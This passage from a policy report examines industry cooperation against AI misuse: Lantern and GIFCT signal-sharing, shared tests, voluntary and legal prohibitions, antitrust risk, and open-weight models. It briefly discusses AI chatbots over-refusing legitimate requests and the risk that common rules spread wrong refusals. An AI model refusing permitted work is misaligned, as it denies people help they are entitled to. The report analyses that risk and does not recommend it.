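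The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched Lantern, a program against child sexual exploitation, in 2023. When a company finds abuse, it can share a "signal", such as a web address, a hash or an account name, and the other companies in the program can check whether the same person or file appears on their services. In one case, Meta shared signals about a man who was distributing abuse material, and Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used them to find 18 accounts that seemed to be buying or selling it.

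Lantern had 31 participating companies at the end of 2025, including three financial institutions, according to Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. They shared 983,602 signals that year. The table compares the reported results with those in Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The table excludes actions already taken by the company that sent the signal.

| Companies acted on | 2024 | 2025 |
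|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Pieces of content | 7,048 | 17,778 |

Action against accounts fell by 69%, although the number of active companies almost doubled. The Tech Coalition attributes changes between years partly to how companies process signals and count results, and it calls the figures a minimum because reporting is voluntary. It also acknowledges that some kinds of signal have become less useful as offenders adapt, and that companies are sharing less account information, which made up only 6,941 (0.7%) of the signals in 2025. As with GIFCT's hashes, the number of items shared is a poor measure of how much abuse the program stops.

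Lantern has only begun to address AI. Companies shared 5,641 signals about AI-related abuse in 2025, up from 327 the year before. All of them were web addresses shared by social media companies, and links to undressing services were the most common type. The Tech Coalition planned to add more companies that offer AI products in 2026.

A company that receives a signal must investigate and find a violation of its own rules before it takes enforcement action. This takes time, but it helps prevent one company's mistake from spreading to the others. As an invented example, suppose each of five companies has a 30% chance of catching a dangerous user and a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging an ordinary one. If the companies act independently, a dangerous person who uses all five loses access everywhere about 0.2% of the time. If one company's flag automatically led to a ban at all five, that figure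 would rise to 83%. But about one in 200 ordinary people who use all five would also lose every account, which would almost never happen if the companies acted independently.

### Extending GIFCT to AI misuse

No comparable program exists for terrorists' use of AI. Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, proposes one, possibly as part of GIFCT. AI developers, platforms and governments would send in information about misuse, analysts would check it, and participants would receive the results. Besides hashes, they would share jailbreaks and patterns of behavior that indicate misuse. Heath argues that developers' risk frameworks concentrate on catastrophic weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and don't treat terrorism as a risk of its own. (Heath runs a startup that works on AI testing and has consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic, so this is an informed view but not a disinterested one.)

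The proposal would fill a gap. A request for help with an ordinary explosive may fall outside the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, and it usually involves no file for GIFCT to hash. But GIFCT's working group on AI identified obstacles that a new program would have to overcome, including privacy law and low participation by small AI companies. GIFCT warned that extremists look for the most permissive or least prepared services. If those services don't join, the program's warnings will mostly reach companies that already refuse such requests.

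Heath would also include governments, whose involvement Lantern limits. Lantern's participants promise not to accept direct contributions to the database from governments and to disclose within 14 days any government attempt to gain access, according to BSR, a consultancy that assessed the program's effects on human rights. Intelligence agencies know things about terrorist groups that companies don't, but some governments call their peaceful opponents terrorists. A reasonable compromise would let governments send tips, have independent analysts decide whether to add an entry, and record which government sent each tip.

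### Tests with published results

A shared test can show how companies differ and let each decide whether to change, without requiring them to agree on any rule. The audit by Steel and colleagues and Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark are two examples. Public results can put pressure on a company, as when OpenAI and Meta responded to CCDH's test by describing improvements.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards with new models, but readers can't use them to compare how the three companies treat extremism. Heath reviewed these cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 listed extremism among the content it tested for, and Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on it, but neither company defined the term. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash had no similar language.

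Outside tests of terrorist misuse have mostly been occasional. Heath found two earlier ones, a 2024 West Point study with 2,250 requests and an academic benchmark called XGuard with 3,840 prompts, but neither is repeated regularly. Since a single update can make a model better on one harm and worse on another, the results of a test that nobody repeats soon become a poor guide to the products people use.

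Developers could fund an independent body to run the same test before every major release and publish the results. The body would need to keep some questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models to refuse exactly those. It would also need to include legitimate requests, because companies would otherwise compete to refuse the most (see the section on chatbots).

### Prohibitions that companies adopt voluntarily

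The clearest attempt at a common minimum among AI companies concerns child sexual abuse. In April 2024 Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, and All Tech Is Human, a group that works on technology's effects on society, announced commitments from ten companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. The companies promised to keep abuse material out of their training data, test whether their models could produce it, release models only after checking them for this risk, and publish their progress.

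These commitments go further than a rule in a usage policy because they cover how companies build and distribute models as well as what users may do. Companies outside the Frontier Model Forum also made them, including Civitai, a website where people share image models, and Stability AI, which has released widely used open-weight image models.

The weakness of voluntary commitments is that nobody can compel a company to join or to keep its promise. Neither xAI, whose chatbot later made sexualized images of children, nor Hugging Face was among the ten companies that joined. A voluntary minimum would be more credible if someone outside the companies tested whether each one kept to it and named those that didn't.

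### Prohibitions in law

A law can bind companies that would never sign a voluntary agreement. The EU's ban on undressing tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, so it has no enforcement record yet. The UK government announced a similar ban in December 2025 and planned to include it in a crime bill then before Parliament. These bans are useful because they apply to the tool itself, whereas Ofcom's Grok investigation covers only X.

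Canada's government tabled Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It is the first Canadian bill to place safety duties directly on AI chatbots. Steel and colleagues think it is probably right to regulate the finished product, since companies train the models abroad, outside Canada's jurisdiction. But they warn that this isn't enough, because an app built on a developer's API inherits whatever protection the API provides. In their audit, ChatGPT's API gave harmful answers considerably more often than its website did.

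The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show how they will comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign, but both must still obey the Act. The code lists four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Heath points out that terrorism is not a separate category. Among the public bodies Heath reviewed, only the EU's AI Office can impose large fines and force developers to give it access to their models.

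Laws take time to work, as the unfinished investigations of Grok show, and governments sometimes prohibit things that companies should allow. For example, if the minimum rules shared by all companies banned everything that is illegal in any country, no chatbot could criticize the Thai king.

### The case for keeping differences

In 2020 the legal scholar evelyn douek warned about "content cartels", arrangements in which platforms work together to remove content or users without adequate oversight. Such cooperation tends to begin with material that almost everyone wants removed, especially images of child sexual abuse. Companies then extend it to terrorism and foreign influence campaigns, where people disagree much more about what counts. A joint decision can look more legitimate than one company's even if nobody has checked it. Users may not know which company made a mistake or where to appeal.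 Smaller companies often adopt the large companies' judgments because they can't afford to make their own, which gives the large ones even more power over what people may say.

GIFCT partly fits this description, since its criteria have widened and outsiders can't inspect its database. But its members still decide for themselves what to remove. And douek didn't oppose all cooperation, arguing mainly that companies should have to cooperate openly and answer for the results.

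Differences between companies' policies are also useful as experiments. In 2019 nobody knew whether it was better to delete the slowed video of Nancy Pelosi or to label it. Because YouTube and Facebook chose differently, people could see some of the consequences of each choice. Different policies also suit different users. An adult who wants help with an explicit novel can use a company that allows it, and a school can choose a stricter one.

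The most serious danger of a common rule is that it may be wrong. Suppose five companies each have a 90% chance of making the right decision about a type of request. The table compares five independent decisions with a single decision that binds all five companies.

| Desired result | Five separate decisions | One common decision |
|---|---|---|
| All five refuse something that nobody should provide | 59% | 90% |
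| At least one provides something that people should be able to get | 99.999% | 90% |

A common rule helps when a single permissive company can defeat the others' safeguards, but it hurts when the others are wrongly refusing requests and a single permissive company would be enough to correct the mistake. Whether to coordinate on a type of request therefore depends largely on whether wrongly allowing it would be worse than wrongly refusing it.

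### The case for a common minimum

Supporters of a common minimum can accept most of this and still want a few shared prohibitions. User choice is a good reason for differences when the user bears the consequences. But it doesn't protect a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads to an undressing tool, because she didn't choose the tool and using a stricter one herself wouldn't help. It also doesn't protect people who live near someone building a bomb.

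Experiments also have less value when there is little left to learn. Companies don't need experiments to know that making sexual images of real children is unacceptable.

A minimum could also reduce the pressure on careful companies to weaken their safeguards when rivals do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reserved the right to adjust some safeguards in response to what rivals do. If every major developer had to meet the same minimum, none could gain customers by falling below it.

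These arguments support only a short list of prohibitions. A prohibition belongs on the list if the harm is severe and falls on people who had no say, almost nobody has a legitimate need for the output, and one company's refusal achieves little while others comply. The list also needs definitions that users can read, an appeal to someone outside the company that made the decision, and a date on which each item expires unless the companies renew it. An expiry date would address douek's worry better than a promise of restraint, because companies would have to justify every item again.

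### An agreed harm and a disputed one

AI-generated sexual images of real children meet all of these conditions, so the argument for variety has almost no force here. The child bears the harm, and customers lose nothing legitimate when a company refuses to generate the images. Images from a single permissive generator can also spread widely.

Companies can still make mistakes, because software can misjudge an adult's age and a parent may upload an innocent photo of a child in the bath. Countries also disagree about drawings of fictional characters. A sensible minimum would require every company to refuse to make realistic sexual images of children, while leaving the rules on drawings to each company and national law. It would also require a person to review a ban before the company warned others about the user.

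Altered videos of politicians are much harder to coordinate on. If the industry had agreed in January 2020 to adopt Facebook's rule, which applied only to videos made with AI, the slowed Pelosi video would have stayed up everywhere. Under YouTube's rule, every platform would have deleted it, and perhaps some satire as well. Twitter didn't apply even its own rule consistently.

Supporters of a minimum could reply that a fake video released the night before an election might affect millions of voters who never chose the platform. That is a good reason to act quickly, but companies would still have to decide whether a particular edit is deceptive, satirical or trivial, and governments and parties have an obvious interest in that decision. Companies could share facts, such as the original recording and how someone altered it, and then apply their own rules. This would help them find and understand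 the video without committing them all to the same mistaken decision.

Editing a photograph to undress an adult without their consent is close to an agreed harm, and the EU now treats it as one. Removing someone's hijab in a photograph can also violate their privacy, but a ban on changing head coverings would block many harmless edits. Companies could include non-consensual undressing in a common minimum standard now and compare different approaches to hijab removal.

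### Competition law and the advertisers' alliance

Competing companies can break the law by agreeing to restrict what they sell or whom they deal with. An agreement among AI developers to refuse the same requests could raise that problem, particularly in the United States, and the closest precedent is in advertising.

The World Federation of Advertisers started the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to keep brands away from harmful content. X sued the federation and several advertisers in 2024, claiming that they had illegally boycotted the platform and withheld billions of dollars. The lawsuit led the federation to announce GARM's closure days later, before any judge had ruled on the claims.

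On 26 March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case because X had not shown that it suffered the kind of harm competition law covers, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). X appealed. In July it settled with the federation, which agreed not to revive GARM or create anything similar, as Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026) reports. The settlement did not resolve X's claims against ten advertisers, which X asked the appeals court to reinstate in August, according to MediaPost's *Musk Urges Court To Revive 'Brazen' Suit Against 10 Advertisers* (2026).

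The appeal is partly about who can sue. *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* (Yun, 2026) criticizes the judge for holding that a boycott must involve the plaintiff's competitors. Yun argues that when members of a trade association bargain jointly, they directly harm the company they deal with. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* describes a brief that supports neither side. The institute thinks X has described the right kind of injury but takes no position on whether the alleged boycott reduced competition. If X wins on this point, businesses that several AI developers jointly cut off might also find it easier to sue.

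The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than the court. In September 2025 it approved a final order on the advertising group Omnicom's planned $13.5 billion purchase of a rival, Interpublic. The order bars Omnicom from withholding advertising from publishers because of their political or ideological views, unless an individual client expressly tells it to. This includes views about whether news reporting is true, according to MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*.

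In April 2026 the FTC took action against three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. It alleged that the large agencies had agreed on a "Brand Safety Floor" that covered misinformation, and that websites falling below it risked losing all advertising. The FTC objected that the agreement deprived advertisers of different standards suited to their own needs. A similar order against Havas followed. According to the FTC, its orders now cover the six largest agencies, counting Interpublic.

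A "floor" that competitors agree on is very close to a common minimum, so AI developers have reason to be careful. But the ad agencies settled, and no court has ruled that their standards were illegal. Public Knowledge's *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* argues that the FTC went too far because the order discourages companies from making their own lawful decisions about whom to deal with.

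The risk depends heavily on what the companies agree to refuse. A promise not to make sexual images of children removes no lawful product from the market, but a shared definition of misinformation can cost lawful publishers their income and favor one side in politics. Competition law and the argument about content cartels are therefore both reasons to keep the list of refused content short and close to what is already illegal.

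### Legal protection for AI safety cooperation

Fear of competition law already limits what AI companies discuss. In testimony quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, said that its members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation (training a new model on another model's answers) but had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". The article acknowledges that rivalry between the companies may also hold them back. A company that doesn't want to cooperate can easily use competition law as an excuse.

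US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, was among those that wanted explicit protection for work on AI safety. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security's article appeared, and such guidance wouldn't stop private companies or states from suing.

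Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, have proposed a law instead. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in a bill tracker, lists its introduction in the Senate on 23 July 2026. Representative Bob Latta had offered a similar exemption as an amendment in the House, according to House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. (The authors of the Just Security article helped develop the proposal.)

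The table applies the text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) to four possible agreements.

| Agreement between AI developers | Would the bill protect it? |
|---|---|
| Share a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon | Yes |
| Delay or restrict models that could substantially help people make one | Yes, if they first notify the Justice Department |
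| Warn one another about users who ask for help with ordinary explosives | Apparently not |
| Refuse to undress people in photographs | No |

The bill covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious threats to infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and theft of models, including by distillation. Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce one of these risks. The protection for sharing information doesn't extend to boycotts or exchanging prices. A court could still stop an agreement likely to make the risks worse overall.

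These limits make the bill hard to abuse, but they also keep it from helping with most of the harms in this report's cases. Cooperation on those harms isn't necessarily illegal without the exemption. Lantern and GIFCT already operate without it, and both leave the final decision to each company, which makes them look much less like a boycott. A common minimum would be safer if legislators set the prohibitions and companies cooperated only on how to enforce them.

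### Models that no agreement reaches

An agreement among companies can't control a model that someone has downloaded and altered. If the original developers of the two altered models in Tech Against Terrorism's test signed every commitment described above, the existing copies of those models would not change. GIFCT's working group noted that everyone remains at risk when some models lack safeguards.

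Agreements among the leading companies to restrict dangerous new abilities can still gain time. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in mid-2026, according to Just Security. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025. If all the leading developers restrict a new ability, software makers have those months to fix the weaknesses it could be used to exploit. If one developer releases it freely, software makers lose most of that time, and other companies can train their own models on the answers from that developer's model.

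There is no such delay for things that open models can already do. Even a perfect agreement between the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Grok would not stop someone from making a fake nude of a classmate with a free image model or writing propaganda with Qwen. It would still stop people who only use well-known products and give up after a refusal, and they may be the majority.

Other companies can make altered models harder to use. Most people don't have the hardware to run a large model, so they depend on a website or cloud service to run it. Undressing services also need app stores, advertising, search results and a way to take payments. Lantern already includes payment companies and shares links to undressing services, so it is better placed to act against them than an agreement limited to AI developers. An extended program could include Hugging Face and cloud companies that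 rent out computing power.

None of these measures affects someone who runs a small altered model on a home computer. The developer's last chance to act is before release, when it can test how the model behaves with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the altered model would be too dangerous, the only reliable protection is not to publish the weights. For less extreme harms, such as a fake nude image, society has to rely on laws against making or sharing it and on platforms that remove it quickly.
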